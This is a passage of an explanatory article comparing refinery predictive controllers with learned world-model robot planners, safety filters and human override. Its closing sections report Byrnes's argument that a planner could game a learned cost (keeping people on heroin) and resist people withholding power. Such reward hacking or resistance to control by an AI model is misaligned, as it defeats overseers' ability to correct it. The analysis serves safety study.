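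In talks since 2023, LeCun has argued that such a machine would be controllable by design because it could only take actions that minimize its cost function, and designers could add guardrail terms to that function to prevent harm. Critics dispute how well such terms would work. LeCun is right about how the search would choose actions, but a refinery controller also only minimizes its written objective, and it can still overheat a tube if its model is wrong. Model error could affect LeCun's design too, because even a fixed cost function is calculated from states that trained networks have estimated or predicted.

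### A robot arm that plans with images

Meta researchers have built planners of this kind for robot arms. The model of Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, has two parts. An encoder, which they trained on more than a million hours of internet video, turns an image into a latent state, a large array of numbers that summarizes the image. A smaller network, the predictor, takes this state and an action and predicts the next latent state. They trained the predictor on less than 62 hours of video of people operating robot arms by remote control. The complete planner, V-JEPA 2-AC, works like this:

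1. A camera photographs the scene, and the encoder converts both this image and a photograph of the goal into latent states.
2. The planner draws random candidate actions. Each specifies how far to move and turn the gripper and how much to open or close it, with a maximum movement of about 13 centimeters.
3. The predictor calculates the latent state that each candidate would lead to.
4. The planner scores each candidate by adding up the absolute differences between the predicted state and the goal state. A lower score is better.
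5. It computes the mean and spread of the best candidates, draws new ones from that range, and repeats this for several rounds.
6. The robot carries out the first action of the final plan, takes a new picture and starts again.

The repeated sampling is called the cross-entropy method. Suppose the gripper has to move 10 centimeters to the right, and the first four candidates are −6, 2, 7 and 12 centimeters. If the model is accurate, the best two are 7 and 12. Their mean is 9.5, so the next candidates will be close to the right answer.

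In the timing test, the planner looked only one action ahead, using 800 candidates and 10 rounds, and took 16 seconds per action on one graphics card. A planner based on Cosmos, a video-generation model, took 4 minutes per action with 80 candidates.

Assran and colleagues tested V-JEPA 2-AC in two laboratories that had contributed nothing to the training data. They compared it with Octo, a learned policy that outputs actions without searching. The table gives average success rates over 20 attempts:

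| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

People did part of the planning in the last two tasks. They supplied three images, showing the object in the gripper, near its destination and in place, and the planner switched between them after a fixed number of steps. The 18 steps would take almost 5 minutes of computing. The researchers also tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well, because the model has to infer from the image which way the robot's axes point.

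### Looking several moves ahead

A planner that looks only one move ahead fails when it has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. Suppose a robot has to push a bag of flour across a counter, and its arm is in the same position in the first image and the goal image. The robot has to lower its arm and push before the scene can look more like the goal.

*RoboJEPA* (Zholus, Beltran-Velez et al., 2026) trains models with up to 8 billion parameters on 6,692 hours of robot actions and uses them to plan five steps ahead toward a goal given as a single image. On a real arm, the planner draws 4,096 candidate plans per round, usually for 10 rounds. Planning therefore usually takes about 200,000 predictions and several seconds on a cluster of graphics processors. The robot then carries out two actions and plans again.

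Larger models generally did better. The smallest, with 22 million parameters, lifted an object and held it up in 2% of attempts, and the largest did so in 50%. But the model with 2 billion parameters picked up and placed an object in 31% of attempts, compared with 27% for the largest, a difference of about one attempt in 30.

Increasing model size helped less when the training did not match how the planner used the model. Zholus and colleagues first trained the models to predict at most two steps from their own output. Smaller models then often beat larger ones when a simulated arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance. After the researchers added training on ten-step predictions, performance improved much more consistently with training compute. Plant modeling involves a similar choice. According to Qin and Badgwell, some fitting methods minimize the error one step ahead, while others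 minimize it over a long range.

### Compared with a refinery controller

V-JEPA 2-AC uses the same loop as the heater's controller, but almost every part of it is different:

| | Refinery MPC | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| State | Named quantities, such as temperatures and flows | 360,448 numbers per image without assigned meanings, plus 7 for the gripper |
| Objective | Targets, prices and weights that engineers set | Distance from a goal image |
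| Limits | Bounds on MVs and CVs | A maximum size for each movement |
| Data for the model | 5 to 15 days of experiments on the same unit | Under 62 hours of video from other laboratories |
| Time per solution | Up to a minute, while the plant keeps running | 16 seconds, while the arm waits |
| Horizon | Long enough for the planned moves to take effect | One action |
| Search | A quadratic program, which finds the best plan for the model | Random samples, which may miss it |
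| Response to prediction error | Adds the latest error to later predictions | Plans again from a new image |

For an engineer, the biggest difference is in the state. A refinery engineer can limit the temperature of the heater's tubes to 600 degrees, but none of the 360,448 numbers in the learned model's state is labeled as the position of the cup. The numbers may also leave out information the planner needs. Liu, Huang and colleagues (*Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, 2026) point out that training a model to predict its own latent states does not explicitly encourage it to keep the information that matters for control. They also trained their model to match the measured position and motion of the objects. This improved planning on all four of their tasks, with success rates reaching 98% at pushing a T-shaped block and 87% at moving a cube.

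The goal image is easy to provide, but it specifies more than the task. A photograph of a cup on a shelf also shows the arm, the lighting and everything else on the table, and all of these can affect the score. A refinery's objective omits whatever the engineers did not write down, which can also be a fault, but they can read the objective and add to it.

Planning again from a new image corrects the robot's estimate of where things are, but it doesn't correct the model. If the arm always ends up 1 centimeter lower than the model predicts, every plan aimed at the goal will leave it 1 centimeter too low. A controller that corrected its predictions the way the heater's does would subtract that centimeter from its next prediction, aim 1 centimeter higher and reach the goal. Planning again is enough when the error shrinks with the size of the move. In one test of V-JEPA 2-AC, the gripper had to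 move 10 centimeters, and the action with the best score was a move of about 5 centimeters. If each new plan covered half the remaining distance, the arm would be within 1 centimeter of the goal after four moves.

The robot has an advantage over a refinery because its surroundings mostly stay still while it computes. A refinery heater's temperature would keep changing while a slow solver ran.

### How the search finds the model's mistakes

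A model can be accurate on average and still underestimate the cost of the chosen plan, because the planner picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. Suppose every candidate plan has a true cost of 10, and the model's predictions have random errors with a standard deviation of 1. The lowest prediction will average about 8.5 with 10 candidates, 7.5 with 100, and 6.8 with 1,000. The true cost is still 10, so searching more candidates only increases the error in the chosen plan's predicted cost.

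*Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes a risk in learned planners, where the optimizer keeps choosing actions that the model's errors make look better than they are. Industrial model predictive control has an older form of this problem, in which a target optimizer finds false opportunities in an ill-conditioned gain matrix.

Methods that follow the slope of the predicted cost can make the problem worse. The predicted cost can be written as:

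predicted cost = true cost − optimism

An adjustment can therefore lower the predicted cost either by improving the plan or by increasing how much the model underestimates the plan's true cost, and the optimizer cannot distinguish between the two.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured how the gap between predicted and actual results changed during planning, using a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. From 720 saved states, they let a planner adjust the robot's actions for up to 90 steps, carried out the resulting actions, and compared its distance from the goal with the distance the model predicted. The actual distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 in the first 10 steps, but was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, to about 6.7, so the gap nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

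They then tested whether the model could at least pick the best of eight finished plans. Picking at random would succeed 12.5% of the time.

| Source of the plans | Best plan picked | Actual error of the picked plan | Average optimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long search using the model | 12.0% | 24.3 | 17.4 |
| Recorded actions from similar states | 27.0% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| A network trained to propose plans | 22.0% | 23.0 | 1.2 |

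The same model helped compare plans that resembled its training data but was no help with plans produced by a long search. This may be partly because eight results of the same search are about equally good and therefore hard to rank, but that would not explain why the model's predictions were so much more optimistic for the plans from the search.

The search results also varied between runs. In three runs on the same 50 tasks, each with its own start and goal in the maze, the planner solved 68%, 80% and 68%. On almost half of the tasks, it succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Starting the lowest level of planning with five times as many candidates did not raise the average success rate.

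### Keeping the search close to the data

One reason for these errors is that planners try actions unlike any in the training data. A walking robot's recorded actions move its legs in coordination, but a standard planner starts by sending unrelated random commands to all eight joints. Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-JEPA*, give a bound on the harm this can do:

error on the planner's first candidates ≤ error on the training data + *B*√(*D*/2)

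Both errors are averages, *B* is the largest possible error, and *D* measures how much the planner's actions differ from those in the data. If *D* is 0.02, the extra error is at most a tenth of *B*. The bound covers only the first round of candidates and a single prediction, so it does not limit the error in later rounds of a long search.

To make *D* small, Couso Coddou and colleagues train a network that turns random numbers into realistic short sequences of actions, called skills. The planner then searches over the random numbers. On four standard tasks, planning with ordinary actions reached 87% of goals 20 steps away but only 42% of those 80 steps away. Planning with skills raised success at 80 steps to 62%. For the walking robot, it raised success at goals two maze cells away from 0.4% to 38%, but success at four cells was only 6%. The improvement held for four different planners, including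 one that picks the best of its first random candidates, so it does not depend on one search method.

Refineries instead address the same problem by running plant tests to collect data that cover the moves the controller may later make. Recordings of people operating robots are more like a refinery's ordinary operating records than its test data.

The planner of Liu, Fang and colleagues, CriticJEPA, takes its candidates from the proposal network in the table above and uses the world model mainly to choose among them. It may also improve each candidate for a few steps, with a penalty for moving far from the original proposal. This works much like move suppression, except that it discourages departures from recorded behavior instead of changes to the MVs. The table compares the methods on the maze, averaged over three world models. Computing is in trillions of operations per attempt:

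| Method | Success | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Long search using the model | 67.6% | 131 |
| One proposal, with no comparison | 44.7% | 0.25 |
| Best of many proposals | 78.7% | 1.62 |
| Proposals improved for five steps, then compared | 89.1% | 5.11 |

In a separate test with one model, two improvement steps raised the success rate from 84.0% to 94.7%, but with 20 steps it was only 90.7%. These experiments were all in simulation, where the researchers could return the robot to exactly the same state to check each prediction.

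### Searching or using a trained policy

V-JEPA 2-AC beat Octo at every task that involved an object, but this doesn't show that planning is generally better than a learned policy. Newer policies do better on some tasks. Zholus and colleagues compared their largest planner with two policies that follow written instructions:

| | Grasp | Lift and hold | Pick up and place |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboJEPA (planner) | 67% | 50% | 27% |
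| π0-FAST (policy) | 22% | 12% | 40% |
| π0.5 (policy) | 5% | 0% | 53% |

The policies did best on the task that looks hardest. The researchers suggest this is because the policies' training data consist mostly of picking up and placing objects and rarely contain instructions such as "lift." A planner with a goal image does not depend on the wording. But the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the policies received text instead of an image and controlled the arm differently. The policies sent the robot 15 commands a second, while the planner needed several seconds for each plan.

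*CriticJEPA* allows a closer comparison, because its proposal network can act almost as a policy if the robot carries out just one proposal. This succeeded every time at moving a cube and at crossing a set of four rooms, so using the world model to compare proposals could not raise the success rate. The older planner, which relied on a long search, moved the cube in only about half of its attempts. In one version of the model, improving a smaller set of proposals for five steps lowered success with the cube from 100% to 92%.

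The world model was more useful for pushing a T-shaped block. With the two-level version of the model, a single proposal succeeded in 34.7% of attempts, the best of many proposals in 52.0%, and proposals improved for five steps in 57.3%. The long search succeeded in 43.3%, which was better than the policy alone but worse than using the policy and search together.

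## Which safeguards carry over to learned world models

A refinery's safeguards against its controller are written limits, plans that always leave a permitted next move, a separate shutdown system, and operators who can take over. The limits and plans rely on the plant model's predictions, so they change most when a neural network replaces that model. The shutdown system and operators rely less on the model, but they need instruments and manual controls that a robot or software agent may not have.

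### Writing "do not spill" as a limit

No number in a latent state represents whether the candy is about to fall out of the bag, so an engineer can't limit this as easily as the temperature of the heater's tubes. A formula for it would also be hard to write, because it would have to describe how the gripper, the soft bag and every piece of candy affect one another.

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) replaced the formula with a classifier. They recorded a robot arm near an open bag of Skittles. The arm moved at random in 1,000 recordings, picked up the bag safely in 150, and spilled candy in another 150. They labeled the images of spills by hand and trained a small network to score each latent state, with a negative score for a spill.

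This score turns negative only once candy is on the table. The researchers therefore trained another network to estimate a safety value, *V*, which also takes the future into account:

*V*(state) = the lower of score(state) and the highest *V* that any action can reach next

Suppose the arm has just jerked the bag upward. Nothing has fallen yet, so the score is still 1. But if every possible action now leads to a spill with a *V* of −1, the present state also has a *V* of −1. The network learned these values by trial and error inside the world model, so the robot did not have to spill more candy. In a simulated task with blocks, *V* turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen.

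The complete system, a latent safety filter, checks every proposed action 15 times a second. If the predicted *V* is above 0.3, the arm carries out the proposed action. Otherwise it carries out the action that the filter rates safest. Nakamura and colleagues tested the filter with a policy that tended to lift the bag by its closed end. The policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills involved only one piece each.

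The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colors, but it failed on two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder recognized the bags as similar while the model mispredicted how they would move. They also point out that the filter can prevent only outcomes the model can predict, so its training data must include some failures. By contrast, a refinery engineer can set a limit on tube temperature without first having a tube burst.

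A learned limit is also harder to change. Lowering the tube limit from 600 degrees to 590 takes seconds, but a new rule for the bag would require new labels and more training. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a filter that avoids the retraining. The user supplies an image of what the robot should avoid, and a calibrated threshold determines how similar a situation must be to count as a failure. However, a picture of a hazard, like a goal image, also shows many things unrelated to the hazard.

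### Keeping a trusted model for the limits

The proof that a permitted move will always exist needs a bound on the model's error and a terminal set, and a learned world model usually comes with neither. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2011) solves this by using two models. The controller uses a simple linear model with a known error bound to determine which plans are allowed, and a learned model, which can be a neural network, to choose the best of them.

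The unstable plant from earlier, with next *x* = 2*x* + *u* and errors of up to 0.2, stays safe as long as the controller keeps 2*x* + *u* between −0.6 and 0.6. Suppose the state is 0.3 and the learned model has learned that the plant drifts upward by 0.15 at each step. The best move is −0.75, which brings the state to 0. The simple model predicts −0.15, which is within the safe range, so the controller makes the move. Without learning, it would have chosen −0.6 and ended at 0.15.

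Now suppose the learned model is badly wrong and predicts a downward drift of 1. The best move under that model is 0.4, but the simple model predicts that this move would bring the state to 1.0, which is outside the range. The controller therefore makes the closest permitted move, 0, and the state ends up between 0.4 and 0.8. The plant is poorly controlled but can still recover.

Aswani and colleagues proved that if the controller's optimization problem has a solution at the start, it has one at every later step, and the plant stays within its limits whatever the learned model predicts. The proof assumes that the error bound is correct, that sensors measure every state, and that a terminal set exists. In one experiment, they deliberately made the learning on a small four-rotor helicopter unstable, and the checks run on the simple model kept the helicopter from crashing. In another, a controller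 that learned how much heat people, equipment and sunshine added to a room used up to 30% less energy than the room's existing thermostat control on warm days and up to 70% less on cooler days.

A simple model could keep a robot arm's gripper inside a permitted space while a learned model plans what to do there. This could work because engineers can measure the arm's joints and bound the simple model's errors. It would not help keep the arm from spilling candy, since nobody has a simple model of spilling with a known error bound.

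### Checking another controller's actions

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, separate safety from performance completely. Their predictive safety filter checks the actions of any other controller, which can be a learned policy or a person, and has no performance goal of its own. It works like this:

1. The other controller proposes an action.
2. The filter searches for a plan that begins as close as possible to that action, respects every limit, and ends in a terminal set.
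3. If a plan can begin with the proposed action, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise it substitutes the first action of the closest plan.
4. If it later finds no full-length plan, it looks for a shorter one. When the model is exact, the rest of the previous plan always qualifies.
5. If the plan runs out, the system has reached the terminal set, and a simple rule keeps the system safe from there.

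Without disturbances, the unstable plant's safe states run from −1 to 1. If the state is 0.3, a proposed input of 0.5 would take it to 1.1, from which the plant could not recover, so the filter would apply 0.4 instead.

The filter can use a learned model, but it restricts its plans to situations where the model's uncertainty is low. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested this on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The initial data covered only positions near the bottom. The terminal set was slow movement within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, where the filter can safely do nothing, so every action needed a backup plan for returning there. The learning controller reached the top after 8 attempts, or about 30 seconds of practice, without breaking a limit. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

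The theorem gives a probability that the system will respect its limits forever. It requires that, with the same probability, the model's error bound holds at every future step, which is a much stronger condition than the bound holding 99% of the time at each step. The system must also be able to correct small deviations. For the pendulum, the researchers chose the safety margin by simulating random cases.

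Small violations of these assumptions can make the filter fail. *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021) therefore adds a backup optimization problem with soft limits, which always has a solution and steers the system back to where the original filter works. Refineries use soft limits for much the same reason.

Size is a bigger obstacle for world models. Didier, Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Adaptive Model Predictive Safety Certification for Learning-based Control*, demonstrated a related method on linear systems with up to 16 state dimensions, whereas the latent state of the Skittles robot has 98,304 numbers. Nobody can pick out a terminal set by looking at a latent state, as they can for a pendulum, where hanging still is an obvious choice. The safety value *V* is a learned substitute for that set, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that their filter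 has no formal guarantee.

### Allowing for errors in the world model

A world model can also predict a safe outcome that could not happen. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy trained a model of a car on recordings that never showed it entering one dangerous area (*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, 2025). When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the imagined car jumped to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would have allowed the car to enter.

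Their own filter, UNISafe, compares the predictions of several networks and treats strong disagreement as a failure to avoid. They tested it in simulation on an arm that had to pull the middle block from a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions:

| | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary latent filter | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| UNISafe | 72% | 20% | 8% |

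UNISafe's statistical guarantee limits only how often the filter flags a familiar situation as unfamiliar, not how often it misses an unfamiliar situation or how often the robot fails.

Several networks can also agree on a wrong prediction. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) simulated a car that went 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had in the training data. The networks disagreed no more in that area than elsewhere, and the car hit an obstacle. Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares each prediction with the next observation, as the heater's controller does. It uses recent errors to set a radius around the next predicted state, searches within that radius for the lowest *V*, and bases its decision on that value. In the slippery area the errors grew, the radius widened, and the car turned away in time.

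They also did 480 runs on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a trash can. When the camera images reached the world model ten steps late, their filter prevented twice as many failures as the best other filter.

Cao and Bansal proved a bound on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. With their settings for the real arm, there is at least a 75% probability that, over a run of *T* steps, this happens on no more than the following share of them:

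0.20 + 0.25 + 17/*T*

For a run of 20 seconds, or 300 steps, the bound is about 51%. Because it allows the error to exceed the margin on about half of all steps, it provides little assurance about where the tomato will land. The bound also assumes that new runs resemble the calibration runs, but the filter's interventions can make them different. Cao and Bansal say that the method has no formal safety guarantee.

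### When the encoder leaves out the obstacle

A safety filter with a tighter statistical bound can still fail to distinguish dangerous actions from safe ones. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) simulated a ball in a maze with a randomly placed block. The block appeared in the camera images, but the encoder, trained only for prediction and planning, left it out of the latent state. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. A filter that used the planner's latent state treated both scenes the same in every pair, rejecting the push in 484 pairs and allowing it in 116.

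Yet this filter met its target of allowing at most 2% of dangerous actions. Mootz and colleagues set its threshold by conformal calibration, which uses examples that the filter has not trained on. They ranked 598 dangerous actions by how dangerous the filter rated them and put the threshold at the 11th lowest rating. A new dangerous action drawn in the same way then has less than a 2% chance of getting through.

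In the test, 1.8% of all dangerous actions got through, compared with 15.3% of those made dangerous by the block. The bound is an average over all dangers, most of which were the maze's walls.

Mootz and colleagues then compared three ways of using the safety labels, with the same planner and the same 2% target:

| Source of the filter's information | Safe actions blocked | Block dangers allowed | Goals reached |
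|---|---|---|---|
| The planner's latent state | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| A world model also trained on safety labels | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| A separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of its goals, but 37% of all episodes ended with the ball touching a wall and 11% with it touching the block. The separate encoder cut these shares to 6% and 1%.

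These results come from one simulated maze, and the calibration used random pushes. A planner searches for its actions, so it may be more likely than random pushes to find dangerous ones that the filter rates as safe. Mootz and colleagues leave it to future work to extend the bound to planned actions.

### What could serve as a trip system

The separate encoder is a step toward the independence of a refinery's safety system, but it uses the same camera images as the planner, so a dirty lens could mislead both. Mootz and colleagues point out that a second encoder can recover information the first one discarded, but not information the camera never captured.

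A real equivalent needs a hazard that an instrument can measure directly, a fixed threshold, and an action that makes things safe. For some hazards, a robot or a software agent could have all of these:

| | Measurement | Automatic response | Harm it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery heater | Tube temperature | Cut off the fuel | Damage before the trip |
| Robot arm | Force or speed | Brake the motors | A bag already spilling |
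| Software agent | Money spent or files changed | Withdraw its access | A message already sent |

Braking brought the ball in the maze to rest in all 2,500 trials that Mootz and colleagues checked, and the ball touched nothing afterward. But Nakamura and colleagues note that once the arm has yanked up the wrong end of the bag, neither slowing down nor turning the bag will keep the candy in. No simple instrument detects an impending spill, so a trip system for spills would need its own learned classifier.

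A software agent's bank could refuse to transfer more than $500 a day, however the agent arrived at its plan. But no meter can detect whether an email reveals a secret or a deleted file was important. Cutting off the agent's access mid-task can also do harm, for example if it has deleted a customer's old record but not yet saved the new one. The English reactor whose computer left the cooling water stuck at a low flow had the same problem.

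### What a person could take over

An operator needs to see the controller's predictions in a readable form. Cao and Bansal trained a network that turns latent states back into pictures. When their filter stopped an arm near a vase, the picture of the worst case showed the vase falling over. Such a picture is far more useful to an operator than thousands of unlabeled numbers. But the picture also comes from a learned model, and the search for the worst case can produce physically impossible states.

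Nobody can approve 15 actions a second, so a person can supervise such a robot only by stopping it or taking control. People can take control of a robot arm by operating it remotely. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tests, however, the filter overrode the human operator. It stopped the person from pulling the bag up sharply, and slowed the arm when the person moved the bag from side to side. A refinery's safety system can overrule operators too, but it acts on a measured temperature or pressure, while the robot's filter relies on a learned score. That score was wrong about the M&M's, so an operator may sometimes need a way to overrule the filter.

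Systems that plan with learned world models also have less to fall back on when the planner is stopped than a refinery does, where PID loops keep the plant producing. In Cao and Bansal's simulations, some runs remained unfinished because the ordinary policy had never learned to resume after an intervention. A software agent may have no automatic fallback at all. A person can take over if the agent handles ten orders a day, but if it handles ten thousand, the company may be reluctant to switch it off even when something looks wrong.

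### Can guardrail costs make a system safe?

LeCun calls his approach objective-driven AI and considers it safe by construction because its cost function includes guardrail terms. He has also argued that intelligence alone does not produce a drive to dominate.

Steven Byrnes, who works on giving such machines safe motivations, thinks this leaves out the hard part. In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), he collects everything LeCun's 2022 paper specifies about the built-in cost. The cost would be high near extreme heat or when the machine holds dangerous tools, and low when it sees that people nearby are happy. LeCun's paper does not explain how to calculate any of this.

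Byrnes guesses that designers might have people rate video frames for whether those nearby are happy or in pain, then train a network to reproduce the ratings. The machine could then get an excellent score by keeping people on heroin, or by making a film with odd textures that the network rates as extremely happy. The planner would look for situations with low predicted costs, and in some of these the network, or the critic that estimates later costs, would be wrong.

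In the maze experiments with a simulated four-legged robot, a longer search nearly doubled the gap between predicted and actual results, which gives this part of the argument some support. Byrnes also argues that a capable machine would not need a drive to dominate to resist control. If its cost function penalized a low battery, it would have a reason to prevent people from withholding power. None of the robot experiments tests this claim.

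*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, suggests changes to LeCun's design. It concedes that the design is not provably safe, but neither are mainstream methods such as training on human feedback. This is a fair defense of working on the design, but it does not support the claim that guardrail costs make a machine safe by construction.

Industrial practice supports LeCun on guardrails that limit actions, since a refinery controller can nearly always keep its own MVs within hard limits. Similarly, a planner that considers only arm movements of up to 13 centimeters will never choose a longer one. A guardrail against hurting people, however, depends on predicting and recognizing harm, and the block in the maze shows how a network can fail to detect a visible hazard.

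Refineries also limit the harm a bad objective can do by giving the controller a narrow job. The heater's controller might waste fuel or overheat the oil, but its off switch is not one of its manipulated variables, and its model contains nothing about the people who might switch it off. Byrnes's argument about resisting control therefore hardly applies to this controller. It would apply much more to the machine LeCun proposes, which would have a broad model of the world and many ways to act on it.

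The two approaches differ most in whether people can correct the objective later. Engineers keep adjusting an MPC after they switch it on. LeCun wants the built-in cost to be immutable, even to changes from outside, so that the machine cannot drift toward bad behavior. Another module could still adjust the cost's effect for different tasks. An immutable cost would stop the machine from loosening its guardrails, but it would also stop people from fixing a bad one. A refinery avoids this trade-off by letting engineers, but not the optimizer, change the objective.

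Repeated repair works in a refinery partly because most mistakes cost money but leave the plant intact, so engineers can try again. Byrnes doubts that repeated repair would work as well for a powerful planner, even if researchers could reproduce a failure on their own computers, because the planner's search could find another error in the corrected cost function.
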